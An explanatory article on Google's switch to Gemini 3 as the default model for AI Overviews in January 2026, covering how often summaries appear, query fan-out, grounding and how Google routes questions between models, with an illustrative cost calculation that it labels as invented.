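# Google's January 2026 switch to Gemini 3 in AI Overviews and its link from follow-up questions to AI Mode

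## What Google changed on 27 January 2026

AI Overviews are the short AI-written summaries that Google places above the usual links for some searches. On 27 January 2026, Google made Gemini 3, then its newest family of AI models, the default for these summaries worldwide. The same day, it let people searching on phones ask a follow-up question under a summary and continue in AI Mode, its conversational form of search.

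### Web search and Google's two AI features

A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a question. Programs called crawlers follow links across the web and copy the pages they reach. Google stores the contents in an index that, like the index of a book, lists the pages dealing with each word or topic. When someone enters a query, ranking software takes candidate pages from the index and orders them by signals such as how well the words match, which other sites link to the page and how recent it is. The user then sees a results page with a title, a link and a line or two of text for each entry, and often some advertisements. In this classic arrangement, the user usually has to click through to another website to read the answer.

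A language model is software trained on a very large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. It produces whole paragraphs by repeating that prediction. The paragraphs read fluently whether or not they are true, and training alone gives the model no knowledge of anything published afterwards. Google partly addresses these problems by having the model write from web pages that Search retrieves for each question.

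An AI Overview combines the two on an ordinary results page. Google (2025) explained that a customized Gemini model works with the company's existing ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. The summary includes links to web pages and appears above the normal list of results. Google shows a summary automatically when its systems determine that one would help, and many searches don't get one.

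AI Mode has its own tab, where the generated answer is the main content on the page. According to Google's help page, AI Mode divides a question into subtopics, searches for all of them at once and answers with links to the web. When confidence in the quality of the answer is too low, it may show a set of web links instead. The user can then reply, and AI Mode treats the reply as part of the same conversation.

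Someone who searches for "why do leaves turn red" may see a paragraph about pigments above the links on the ordinary results page, or only links. In AI Mode, the same search returns a generated answer, and the person can then ask a follow-up question. It can be as short as "earlier in a dry year?" because the subject is already clear from the conversation.

### The Gemini 3 family

Gemini is Google's line of AI models, and the number marks the generation. Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company put it into Search the same day, which it had never done before with a new Gemini model. At first, only paying subscribers could use it there, and only in AI Mode.

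Each Gemini generation comes in more than one size. Gemini 3 Pro is the large version, stronger on problems that take many steps of reasoning but slower and more expensive to run than Gemini 3 Flash. (Google's AI Pro subscription is separate from the Pro model.) The case for having both is that most questions do not need the strongest model. *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches* (Owen, 2026) makes this point about a later generation, using the comparison of a firm that gives routine research to a quick associate and keeps the senior partner for harder work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, likewise told investors on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) that the Flash series "hits the sweet spot of performance and cost". This trade-off matters more for a search engine than for most products, since people expect a results page at once and Google pays for every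 answer.

### The announcement

Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, announced the changes in a short blog post, *Just ask anything*. PPC Land (2026), a trade site about online advertising, dates the post to 27 January.

Stein's first change was to make Gemini 3 "the new default model for AI Overviews globally". A default model answers unless a rule or the user selects another, so there can be exceptions, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally* (2026) described the switch as covering most AI Overviews. Before January, Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* explained, Google sent only the most difficult questions to Gemini 3, using a router, software that judges each question and picks a model for it. The change therefore extended Gemini 3 to summaries for ordinary questions, for all users and without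 a subscription. Stein did not specify whether the model was Pro or Flash. He also did not promise summaries on more searches, and said Google would go on showing them "for questions where it's helpful".

The second change, the follow-up link, was narrower in scope and worked only on mobile devices. It was available worldwide except in markets that lacked the two features it connects, and Thurrott's *Google's AI Overviews In Search Now Let Mobile Users Ask Follow-Up Questions* gave France as an example. Asking a question under a summary opened AI Mode and kept the summary's context, so the user did not have to describe the subject again. The link was a new way to open the same AI Mode that, as Thurrott pointed out, people could already open with a button under the search bar.

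Stein justified the changes by arguing that a simple result is enough for a sports score or the weather, but that a person with a complex question or task should be able to move straight into a conversation with a capable AI system. As evidence for joining the two features, he cited Google's own testing, which found that "people prefer an experience that flows naturally into a conversation" and that keeping the context made Search more helpful to them.

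Stein's account of the tests is thin support for the new design because it omits the number of people tested, the design they compared the new one with, and the measure of helpfulness. A preference for a smoother interface also does not show that the answers are better, and the post gave no accuracy figures to back its description of Gemini 3's summaries as "best-in-class". Engadget expected the new model to produce more credible and relevant summaries, but this was a forecast made on the day of release.

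Google had other reasons for the move. In its 2025 account of AI Overviews, it reported that people who use the feature search more, are more satisfied with their results, and ask new and more complex questions. It also reported that engagement is even higher among users aged 18 to 24. Competition probably mattered too. Tech Brew's *Google search goes AI Mode* (2025) presented AI Mode as Google's answer to ChatGPT and Perplexity, AI apps that people had begun to use for searches they might once have typed into Google. A follow-up link gives people with a second question less reason to switch to one of those apps.

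### From the 2024 launch to the switch

AI Overviews were twenty months old when Google changed the model. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, traces them to Search Generative Experience, an experiment that Google unveiled in May 2023 for users who opted in. The main steps after that were these:

- May 2024: Google renamed the experiment AI Overviews and launched it for users in the United States. Within days one summary suggested glue as a way to keep cheese on a pizza, an idea that came from an old forum post.
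- 30 May 2024: Liz Reid, then head of Search, replied to the criticism. Reid attributed the errors to misread queries, missed nuance and "data voids", subjects on which the web holds little reliable material. Reid also reported fewer than one violation of Google's content policies per 7 million unique queries with a summary, a rate that covers policy violations and leaves out ordinary factual mistakes.
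- October 2024: Google began extending AI Overviews to more than a hundred further countries and territories.
- March 2025: Google started testing AI Mode.
- 20 May 2025: Google opened AI Mode to everyone in the United States, as MacRumors' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Mode in Search* (2025) reported. The same week it brought a custom version of Gemini 2.5 to both features there, according to Google's *How well do you know our I/O 2025 announcements?* (2025).
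- October 2025: Google expanded AI Mode globally.
- 18 November 2025: Google launched Gemini 3.
- December 2025: Google was testing the passage from an AI Overview into AI Mode, by the account of Li, in *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer*.
- About 20 January 2026: Stein announced that Gemini 3 Pro would write AI Overviews for some complex questions, in English, for subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans.
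- 27 January 2026: Gemini 3 became the default for AI Overviews, and the follow-up link went live on mobile.

When Gemini 3 launched, only subscribers could use it in Search. Ten weeks later, Google brought it to AI Overviews, the feature with the largest audience.

### How many people see AI Overviews

The figures for that audience come from Google. In October 2024, when it expanded AI Overviews to more countries, Google (2024) said they reached more than 1 billion users a month. The figure was 1.5 billion in May 2025 and 2 billion soon afterwards, according to Briefly's *Google's AI Overviews have 2B monthly users*, a digest of a TechCrunch report. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives the latest figure, over 2.5 billion a month, or about three in ten people alive. It also reports Pichai's remark that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users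 in just a year. In the July 2026 earnings remarks, Pichai repeated the AI Mode milestone but gave no new number for AI Overviews. The older figure of 2 billion is still in use, and Rijo cited it as late as August 2026.

Google shows AI Overviews to people who haven't asked for them, so a count of monthly users measures exposure more than demand. PC Gamer's writer had installed a browser extension to hide them. People who use AI Mode have more often chosen to, but that has been less clear since January 2026. Li found that on phones, tapping "Show more" to finish reading a summary also leads into AI Mode. Pichai's total does not separate people who arrive that way from people who open AI Mode on purpose.

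### The position in December 2026

Gemini 3 is no longer the newest model in Search. Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default in AI Mode on 19 May 2026, and on 12 November Stein (2026), in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, announced the worldwide release of Gemini 4 Hydrogen in Search. Hydrogen is now the default in AI Mode for all users and also answers the hardest questions in AI Overviews, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*. Pro and Ultra subscribers can use a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in AI Mode. Google has removed the model's name from the top of the AI Mode page, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*. The follow-up link introduced with Gemini 3 remains, and Google has extended it to desktop computers. Pichai said in July that the company had combined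 AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience, and by November Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, wrote that those two features and traditional Search were becoming a single product.

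## When an AI Overview appears and how it is put together

Google's guide for website owners gives "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" as an example of a search that Google's AI features handle. To put a summary above the links for that search, Google has to judge that one is worth showing, run several related searches, collect pages from the results, have a Gemini model write a short answer from them, and attach links. Google has outlined how it searches, collects pages and adds links, but it has published much less about when a summary appears, how many searches it runs and which software picks the pages. Outsiders have tried to work these out from measurements, court records and experiments.

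### The decision to show a summary

Google set two conditions for showing an AI Overview in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025): the summary should add to what people already get from ordinary Search, and Google should have high confidence in its quality. The lawn question easily meets the first condition because there are several remedies a gardener may want to compare. Rijo reports that Google's documentation for advertisers describes the typical trigger as a query with no single right answer.

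Google also tries not to show summaries for searches about highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and to limit them where there is little reliable material on the web. They may not appear for breaking news, where facts can change quickly. Google has not published its thresholds or a list of the topics, or said whether it decides to show a summary before or after writing it. Because the second condition concerns the answer itself, Google may write some summaries and then decide not to show them, but this is an inference.

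### How often summaries appeared in spring 2026

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery of Washington University in St. Louis tested how these rules work in practice. Every 24 hours, their program exported the popular or fast-rising searches in 19 topic categories from the US version of Google Trends. It typed each search into Google in a fresh Chrome browser, with no cookies or search history, from an Amazon data center in Northern Virginia. When it found an AI Overview, it expanded the text and saved it with its links. The program ran 55,393 searches from 13 March to 21 April 2026.

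Google showed a summary for 7,583 of the trending searches, or 13.7%. Some searches trended on several days, and counting each distinct search only once raises the rate to 16.03%.

Searches phrased as questions brought up a summary 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. Xu and colleagues counted a search as a question if it began with one of 15 words, such as "who", "how" or "is". The rate was 84.3% for questions starting with "how" and 73.4% for "why", but only 47.9% for "who" and 39.8% for "did", which often ask for a single fact. Most summaries still appeared for searches that were not questions, because questions made up only 8% of the sample.

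Longer searches also produced summaries more often, from 3.4% of two-word searches to 58.1% of those with six or more words. Single-word searches were an exception, at about 10%. Long searches are more often questions, which explains part of the increase, but even among non-questions the rate reached 38.7% at six or more words. The lawn question begins with "how" and has nine words, so both its wording and its length put it among the searches most likely to get a summary.

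The rates also differed widely by topic, as these ten of the 19 categories show:

| Topic | Searches | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hobbies and leisure | 1,185 | 46.1% |
| Science | 1,560 | 39.9% |
| Health | 278 | 26.6% |
| Business and finance | 3,360 | 26.2% |
| Entertainment | 8,251 | 16.3% |
| Sports | 28,446 | 9.8% |
| Law and government | 2,924 | 9.6% |
| Politics | 2,166 | 7.5% |
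| Climate | 1,735 | 7.4% |
| Beauty and fashion | 142 | 3.5% |

Xu and colleagues link the low rates for politics and law to Google's stated caution about sensitive topics, and interpret the differences between topics as undisclosed editorial choices. The health figure complicates this interpretation, since health is also sensitive and its rate was nearly double the overall rate. A simpler explanation is that a trending political search may consist of a politician's name or refer to a story a few hours old, either of which could lower the rate without any special rule for politics. The comparison by topic does not control for the wording of searches, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

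Summaries sometimes appeared even during major news events. On 2 April, a day of heavy search traffic that the researchers link to the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission, 32.1% of searches produced a summary. On 16 March, after the Oscars and the selection of teams for the US college basketball tournament, the rate was 22.3%. But the researchers found no general tendency for topics with more searches to have more summaries.

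The 13.7% figure depends heavily on what was trending. Sports supplied 51% of the searches, and without them the rate would be 17.8%. Trending searches also poorly represent the many rare, less urgent ones that people type every day. The program searched from one place in the United States with no personal history, so the results do not show how summaries vary by country or by user. Because the study began six weeks after Gemini 3 became the default, it cannot show whether the new model made summaries more or less common.

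### Why other studies report other rates

Pew Research Center tracked a panel's searches in March 2025 and found AI summaries for about 18% of them, according to PPC Land. Studies of keyword lists have found rates from 6.49% to 85%. These figures can all be right because they cover different sets of searches at different times.

A keyword list usually counts each phrase once, however many people search for it, while a panel counts every search its members make. Many of those searches are navigational, meaning that the person types the name of a website, such as "youtube", in order to visit it and has little use for a summary. Navigational searches make up nearly 12% of all Google queries, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's (2025) remedies opinion in the government's antitrust case against Google.

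Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that 85% of the keywords on one list brought up a summary, but the rate fell to 16.24% when it weighted each keyword by how often people search for it. The keywords with summaries averaged about 6,100 searches a month, and those without averaged about 178,000.

Weighting can also raise the measured rate. The Medill Spiegel Research Center at Northwestern University tested 160 queries, divided equally among four kinds of search intent and four industries, and got a summary for 43% of them. The center then weighted the results by intent, rather than by popularity as Seer did. Matching the real mix of intents raised the rate to 69%, mainly because people search for information more often than the equal split assumed.

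How often AI Overviews appear also changes over time. Semrush sells software for search engine optimization (SEO), the work of making a site easier to find through search. It followed more than 10 million keywords through 2025 and found AI Overviews for 6.49% of them in January, 24.61% in July and 15.69% in November. *Gemini 3 and a Google bug left 1 in 10 AI Overviews*, from the SEO software company SE Ranking, reports that fewer of the company's keywords brought up AI Overviews after the January 2026 switch. SE Ranking could not tell whether the model or a bug was the cause.

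The studies agree more closely on which searches get summaries than on how many do. In both Pew's data and the Washington University study a year later, questions were the most likely to bring up a summary. In Pew's data, searches starting with words such as "who" or "why" did so 60% of the time. The rate was 8% for searches of one or two words and 53% for those of ten or more.

Only Google can measure how often AI Overviews appear across all its searches. Its executives gave the share of US queries with an AI Overview, as of October 2024, in testimony for the antitrust case, but the public version of the court's opinion redacts the number. The available rates therefore cover only particular samples at particular times.

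### Splitting the question into several searches

A single page may not cover every part of the lawn question. A page about weedkillers, for example, may leave out prevention. Google handles this with query fan-out, in which the model generates a set of related searches and Google runs them at the same time. Google's examples for the lawn question include "remove weeds without chemicals", a search about the best weedkillers and another about prevention.

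Google documents the technique but not how many searches it usually involves. In a company podcast transcript published by Search Engine Journal, Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, describes AI Overviews as "your normal search with perhaps a few fan outs". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* (2026) covered the podcast in May. For AI Mode, Nick Fox, Google's senior vice president for knowledge and information, has spoken of tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches for a single request, PPC Land reports.

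When Gemini 3 came to AI Mode in November 2025, Google said that fan-out would run even more searches and find relevant pages it might previously have missed, but gave no figures. The same week, the agency Seer Interactive published its own count in *Initial Research*. Seer sent 501 prompts to Gemini 3 through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model. Seer forced the model to use Google Search every time, so that the API would return the searches along with the answer. Gemini 3 ran between 3 and 28 searches per prompt, with an average of 10.7. The average for Gemini 2.5 was 6.01.

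These searches differed from the ones people usually type. They averaged 6.7 words, and 95% had no measurable search volume. About a fifth included the year 2024 or 2025, apparently to find recent pages, and about a quarter included a brand name. A prompt asking for the best payroll software for bookkeepers led to 16 searches, four of which named brands not mentioned in the prompt, including ADP, Gusto and QuickBooks. The model's existing associations can therefore make a company a candidate for the answer before Google has retrieved any pages about it.

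Seer Interactive measured Gemini 3 outside Google Search, so its average does not show how many searches Google runs for a typical AI Overview. Google customizes the models it uses in Search, and Todorovic's "perhaps a few" suggests a smaller number. Seer also used prompts that it tracks for itself and its clients, many of them requests for product or supplier recommendations. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 is more useful, because it supports Google's statement that the new model searches more widely.

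### Retrieving pages, writing the answer and adding links

Google runs the lawn searches against its index and gives the model material from the pages it finds, a technique called grounding or retrieval-augmented generation. This lets the model use current pages without being retrained, which would take weeks or months, according to testimony in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Grounding also helps with obscure facts, on which models are less reliable than on common ones, but the model can still misrepresent the pages.

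Google says it can use a page in an AI Overview only if the page is in its index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract below a link. The site's owner must also not have excluded the page from Google's AI features. The page needs no special markup or files for AI systems.

According to Todorovic, AI Overviews then combines some of the results and summarizes them, using titles, snippets and further context from the pages. Todorovic calls the underlying retrieval and ranking "the old school". Google has tended to add AI to Search as separate components because engineers find it hard to trace faults in AI models, and the AI Overview is one such component, built on top of the older system. Replacing the model in January 2026 therefore did not require Google to rebuild its index, but it could still change which pages the summaries used, since the model also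 writes the fan-out searches.

The finished answer includes links to pages that Google says support its information. Rijo reports that, according to Google, its models also search for more supporting pages while they write. A link beside a sentence about pulling weeds by hand may therefore lead to a page that supports the sentence but was not its source. Google has not explained how it matches links to sentences.

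Fan-out and this extra search help explain why a summary can cite pages that are missing from the ordinary results below it. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of cited domains were missing from those results. A page that ranks well for "remove weeds without chemicals" may rank poorly for the original question. Google explained in 2025 that AI Mode can show different links from AI Overviews for the same question because the two use different models and techniques.

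### Does AI Mode use FastSearch?

Some SEO specialists believe that AI Mode finds its pages with FastSearch, a system that is faster than ordinary Search but returns poorer results. PPC Land notes that Google has not confirmed this.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia found, based on testimony from Liz Reid, that Google uses FastSearch to ground its Gemini models. FastSearch produces a short ranked list from a set of signals called RankEmbed. According to PPC Land, these signals measure how close a query and a page are in meaning. FastSearch is quicker than the full Search ranking because it retrieves fewer documents, but the court found its results to be of lower quality.

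The passage doesn't mention AI Mode or AI Overviews, but both use customized Gemini models, so the finding plausibly covers them. One specialist quoted by Search Engine Journal applied it to AI Overviews. The specialist also guessed, though the court made no such finding, that FastSearch might skip some spam checks, which would explain why spammy sites had appeared in early summaries.

The other evidence is two experiments from May 2025 that Dan Petrovic of the SEO agency DEJAN described in *AI Mode & Page Indexing*. Petrovic first asked AI Mode to open a page on a DEJAN website, and it replied that the page did not exist, although Google had indexed it. Petrovic called this test "a little messy", partly because AI Mode can make up its replies. Petrovic then published a new page with a secret message and waited for Google to index it. The Gemini app could read the message, but AI Mode could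 not. Petrovic concluded that AI Mode relies on a store of content separate from the search index.

Petrovic's post does not mention FastSearch. Others made that connection later, and the results do not fit it well. According to the court, Google grounds the Gemini app through Vertex AI, a cloud service that incorporates FastSearch. Yet the Gemini app passed Petrovic's test, while a model on Vertex AI and AI Mode both failed. The experiment also tested whether each product could open a particular address, which is a different task from finding good pages about weeds.

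Google employees have contradicted the idea of a separate index. Gary Illyes said that Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews all use the Search index for grounding, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Gary Illyes Interviewed On AI Search, Content & SEO* (2025). At a conference covered in The Decoder's *Google says AI content is fine, and SEO basics still apply*, Illyes and a colleague made a similar point and said that the AI features share Search's crawler and ranking systems. FastSearch could still be a quicker way of ranking pages from the same index, as Ryan Anderson, a practitioner quoted by PPC Land, proposed. Lorenzo Schiff, another practitioner quoted there, thought that AI Mode probably has its own retrieval layer but that the tests do not prove a separate index.

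DEJAN said in a later post that AI Mode uses Google's saved copy of a page instead of the live one. This could explain practitioners' reports that AI Overviews repeat text weeks after a site removes it, whether or not FastSearch is involved. For the lawn question, a gardening site's corrected advice may therefore take time to reach the answer. It is still unknown whether Google also considers fewer pages than it would for an ordinary search.

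## How Google chooses the model that writes the answer

Google has several Gemini models, large and small, that could answer the lawn question. It can make one model the default for every question, use a router to choose a model for each question, or let the user pick one from a menu. AI Mode combines all three. The menu does not apply to AI Overviews, because picking a model in the search bar takes the user straight into AI Mode, as Faisal reported in *Google Brings Gemini 4 Neon to Search AI Mode* (2026).

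### How a router works

A router typically makes its choice before any model has written an answer. It estimates the question's difficulty from clues such as its length, subject and number of conditions. The large model answers questions whose estimated difficulty is above a threshold, and the small model answers the rest. "How many feet are in a mile?" would normally go to the small model, while a question about which weedkiller is safe for a new lawn, a dog and a nearby vegetable bed is more likely to go to the large one.

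Google says its router sends the "most challenging", "toughest" or "complex" questions to a stronger model, but it has not explained in its announcements how Search recognizes them.

If a router sends a hard question to the small model, the answer is more likely to be wrong or incomplete, and the user may not notice because a weak answer can read as fluently as a strong one. Sending an easy question to the large model gives the user a good answer, but the user may wait longer and Google pays more than it needed to.

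Lowering the threshold makes the router send more hard questions to the large model, but also more easy ones, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold sorts every question correctly, because a question's wording doesn't always show how hard it is to answer. For example, "Why do people yawn?" is four words long, but scientists still disagree about the answer. A long question about changing a train ticket may be fully answered on one web page.

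When Google routes a search to a different model, the user stays in the same part of Search. Google clarified this in the week it launched Gemini 3, after Jonathon Heard, its industry head for insurance, told an audience in London that Google would automatically move very long and complex searches into AI Mode. A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Land that this was inaccurate, and that Google might use Gemini 3 for such a search but would not redirect the user to AI Mode (*Google Search to route complex queries to Gemini 3*).

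### What routing costs compared with a single default

Suppose an answer costs L from the large model and S from the small one, and the router sends a share r of all questions to the large model. Then:

average cost per question = r × L + (1 − r) × S

The formula can also be written as S + r × (L − S). Every question costs at least S, and each question that goes to the large model costs an extra L − S.

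The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of Google's real costs or accuracy. Out of 1,000 questions, 900 are easy and 100 are hard. The large model costs 1 cent per answer and the small one 0.1 cent. Both models answer 95% of the easy questions correctly. On the hard ones, the large model is right 80% of the time and the small model 50%.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Share sent to large model | Average cost per question | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
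|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large model as default, no router | 100% | 1.00 cent | 935 |
| Small model as default, no router | 0% | 0.10 cent | 905 |
| Router that makes no errors | 10% | 0.19 cent | 935 |
| Router that makes some errors | 12.5% | 0.21 cent | 929 |

The router in the last row sends 20 of the 100 hard questions to the small model and 45 of the 900 easy ones to the large model. The large model therefore receives 125 questions, or 12.5% of the total, and the average cost per question is 0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.2125 cents. The 20 misrouted hard questions lead to six fewer correct answers, and the 45 misrouted easy ones add about 40 cents to the total cost without producing any extra correct answers.

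Even with these errors, routing costs about a fifth as much as using the large model for everything and gets only six fewer answers right. It costs about twice as much as using the small model for everything and gets 24 more answers right.

These results depend on hard questions being rare. If half of the questions were hard, answering with a perfect router would cost 0.55 cents per question, and the saving over a large default would shrink from 81% to 45%. The formula leaves out the cost of running the router itself. Routing is cheaper than a large default only if the router costs less per question than (1 − r) × (L − S), which is about 0.79 cents in the last row.

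Routing is also less worthwhile when the small model is better. If the small model in the example answered 75% of the hard questions correctly, the imperfect router would produce only four more correct answers than the small model alone and would still cost about twice as much.

### The sequence of models in Search

PPC Land traces the models behind AI Mode from Gemini 2.0 in March 2025 to Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. The table below adds Google's announcements about AI Overviews and later models reported in *Google Adds Gemini 3.8 Flash To AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) and *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026). A dash means Google announced no change for that feature.

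| Date | AI Mode | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Custom Gemini 2.0, as an experiment | Gemini 2.0 |
| May 2025 | Custom Gemini 2.5 in the US | Custom Gemini 2.5 in the US |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in the menu for US subscribers | Routing to Gemini 3 planned |
| 26 November 2025 | Router sends the toughest questions to Gemini 3 Pro | – |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash becomes the default worldwide | – |
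| 16 January 2026 | – | Gemini 3 Pro for subscribers' complex questions in English |
| 27 January 2026 | – | "Gemini 3" becomes the default worldwide |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash becomes the default | – |
| 14 August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash in the menu for subscribers | – |
| 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash in the menu for subscribers | – |
| Early November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon in the menu for Ultra subscribers, then also for Pro subscribers | – |
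| 12 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen becomes the default | Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest questions |
| 3 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon in the menu for subscribers | – |

Google has announced far more changes for AI Mode than for AI Overviews, although AI Overviews have the larger audience. When it does announce a change to AI Overviews, the details are sometimes unclear.

### When routing to Gemini 3 began in AI Overviews

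Google announced on 18 November 2025 that in the coming weeks it would send the most challenging questions in AI Mode and AI Overviews to Gemini 3, while faster models continued to handle simpler tasks. The plan covered Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. Google described the change as "enhancing our automatic model selection", which suggests that Search already chose among older models.

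Accounts differ on when Google carried out this plan in AI Overviews. Engadget wrote on 27 January 2026 that Google had used a router to bring Gemini 3 to AI Overviews in November. Statements by Google executives suggest a later date.

On 26 November, Nick Fox wrote on X that Google had "just shipped intelligent automatic model routing to Gemini 3 Pro" for the toughest questions in AI Mode. Fox originally included AI Overviews too, but edited the post about 30 minutes later to remove them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025).

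Robby Stein announced on Friday 16 January 2026 that AI Overviews "now tap into Gemini 3 Pro for complex topics" (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Powered By Gemini 3 Pro For Complex Queries*, 2026). He added that Google was already doing the same in AI Mode. The new routing worked in English for Pro and Ultra subscribers worldwide, reaching more countries than Google had planned in November.

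Two other reports give the same order of events. The Decoder's *Google upgrades AI Overviews with Gemini 3 Pro for complex queries* said routing already worked in AI Mode and was now expanding. Schwartz's *Some Google AI Overviews now use Gemini 3 Pro* said routing came to AI Mode first and to AI Overviews in January. Both reports rely on Stein's post, so they add little independent evidence. Fox's correction is more informative because it shows a senior executive withdrawing the claim about AI Overviews in November.

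Google therefore most likely began routing AI Overviews questions to Gemini 3 in mid-January. Engadget's account closely matches the November plan, and Engadget may have reported the plan as something Google had already done. Google could have run a limited test earlier without announcing it, but none of these statements mentions one. If routing did begin in mid-January, Gemini 3 wrote summaries only for subscribers' complex questions for eleven days, then became the default for everyone.

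### Routing after Gemini 3 became the default

Google's announcement of 27 January does not mention routing. A reader could take "the new default model for AI Overviews globally" to mean that one model wrote every summary. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Now Powered By Gemini 3* noted that Google had not said whether automatic model selection would affect AI Overviews beyond the new default.

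Routing seems to have continued after the switch. The day after the announcement, Search Engine Roundtable described Gemini 3 as the model for most AI Overviews and indicated that Google still used Gemini 3 Pro for subscribers' complex questions. Ten months later, Stein wrote that Google was using Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest questions in AI Overviews, which requires some way of identifying those questions. Google therefore had routing in AI Overviews shortly before the January switch and again in November, and did not announce an end to it in between.

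Google announced the routing to Gemini 3 Pro only for subscribers using Search in English. The change of default model on 27 January mattered more for everyone else, because the default presumably wrote most or all of their summaries. Subscribers could benefit too, because a better default model should give better answers when the router sends it hard questions by mistake.

### Whether the default was Flash or Pro

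Google called the new default only "Gemini 3", a name that covered both the large Pro version and the faster Flash version. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in January* uses the same name, although its next item specifies Gemini 3 Flash for a different feature. Li put "Gemini 3" in quotation marks and noted that AI Mode had received both versions by the end of 2025.

Google has not confirmed which version it meant, but several facts suggest Flash. Stein wrote on 16 January that paying subscribers would get Gemini 3 Pro for complex topics, while "faster models" would handle simpler tasks. If Pro had become the default for everyone eleven days later, subscribers would have lost that advantage and Google would have had little need for the router, but it announced no such changes.

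Google had already made Gemini 3 Flash the default in AI Mode in December, on the day it introduced the model. Everyone in the United States could still choose Pro by selecting "Thinking with 3 Pro" from the menu, and subscribers had higher limits. Google promoted Flash as having Gemini 3's reasoning "at the speed you expect of Search". Speed matters even more for AI Overviews, because they appear on ordinary results pages, where people may only want a link. Google therefore probably didn't use a slower and more expensive model for them than for AI Mode, where people expect a generated answer.

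The evidence for Pro is mainly Google's wording. Google promised a "best-in-class AI response", but that is a marketing phrase it could also apply to a fast model. Pro was the first Gemini 3 model Google released, so early articles often used "Gemini 3" to mean Pro. Search Engine Journal wrote that AI Overviews were getting the reasoning capabilities that had powered AI Mode, but this fits either version, since AI Mode used both.

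Flash is therefore the more likely default, though possibly in a version that outside developers cannot use, since Google customizes its models for Search. Tests of Gemini 3 elsewhere may have measured a different model. Seer Interactive, for example, counted Gemini 3's fan-out searches in the week of the November launch, before Google had introduced Gemini 3 Flash, so its figures almost certainly describe Pro.

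### Gemini 3.5 Flash and the dispute over Flash-Lite

In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced that the company was "upgrading Search with Gemini 3.5 Flash", but only as the default model in AI Mode. The post discusses only the follow-up link in AI Overviews and does not name the model that writes the overviews. Google may have moved AI Overviews to the newer model at the same time, later or not at all.

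By August, observers disagreed even about AI Mode's default model. Search Engine Journal had reported that it was Gemini 3.5 Flash, in line with Google's announcement. But PPC Land reported that practitioners who tested the menu that month, including the SEO consultant Glenn Gabe, said the default for most users was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model.

Both descriptions could be correct for their dates if Google changed the default between May and August without announcing it. Or the default option in the menu could cover more than one model, with a router sending easier questions to Flash-Lite. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

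PPC Land blames the confusion on how Google publishes such changes. Google doesn't name a default model for AI Mode in its documentation, and it can announce a new one in an executive's social media post without adding an entry to the status dashboard where it reports changes to Search. Stein announced Gemini 3.7 Flash on X, for example. A website owner who sees different answers in AI Mode therefore has no official record to check whether the model has changed.

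### Gemini 4 Hydrogen and the missing label

Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November 2026. Stein called it "the new default model in AI Mode" in a post quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search Gets Major Upgrade With Gemini 4 Hydrogen*. Google was also using it in AI Overviews, but only for the hardest questions.

Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, describes the model as fast, cost-efficient and suited to everyday tasks. In January, by contrast, the router sent subscribers' difficult questions to Pro, the large model of its generation. Google does not say in the announcement whether subscribers still get a larger model for some AI Overviews. It may have decided that its fast models had become good enough for hard questions, which would reduce the benefit of paying for a large one, as in the example above, but it has not given this as its reason.

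Google expects Hydrogen to handle typing errors and multi-part questions better, and to run fan-out searches that lead to a wider range of sites. It also promises more images and tables, and better answers in languages other than English. The post, as Schwartz quotes it, gives no measurements of these improvements. Outsiders will have trouble isolating the model's effect because, as Southern noted, Google released it two days into a core update, a broad change to its ranking systems. Either change may have affected a site that gained or lost links in AI answers after 12 November.

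Within days of the release, Google also removed the name of the user's selected model from the header of AI Mode, which now reads only "AI Mode". Rajan Patel, Google's vice president of engineering for Search, confirmed that the removal was deliberate and wrote that the company was considering how "to bring back an indicator for your selected model", Schwartz reported.

Subscribers can still choose a model. According to Faisal, the menu lists Hydrogen for everyday use, Neon for closer analysis and Carbon for the most demanding tasks. But the header no longer names the model, so a screenshot of an AI Mode answer doesn't show which one the user selected. This makes it harder to compare answers from different people.

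### Which model writes ordinary AI Overviews now

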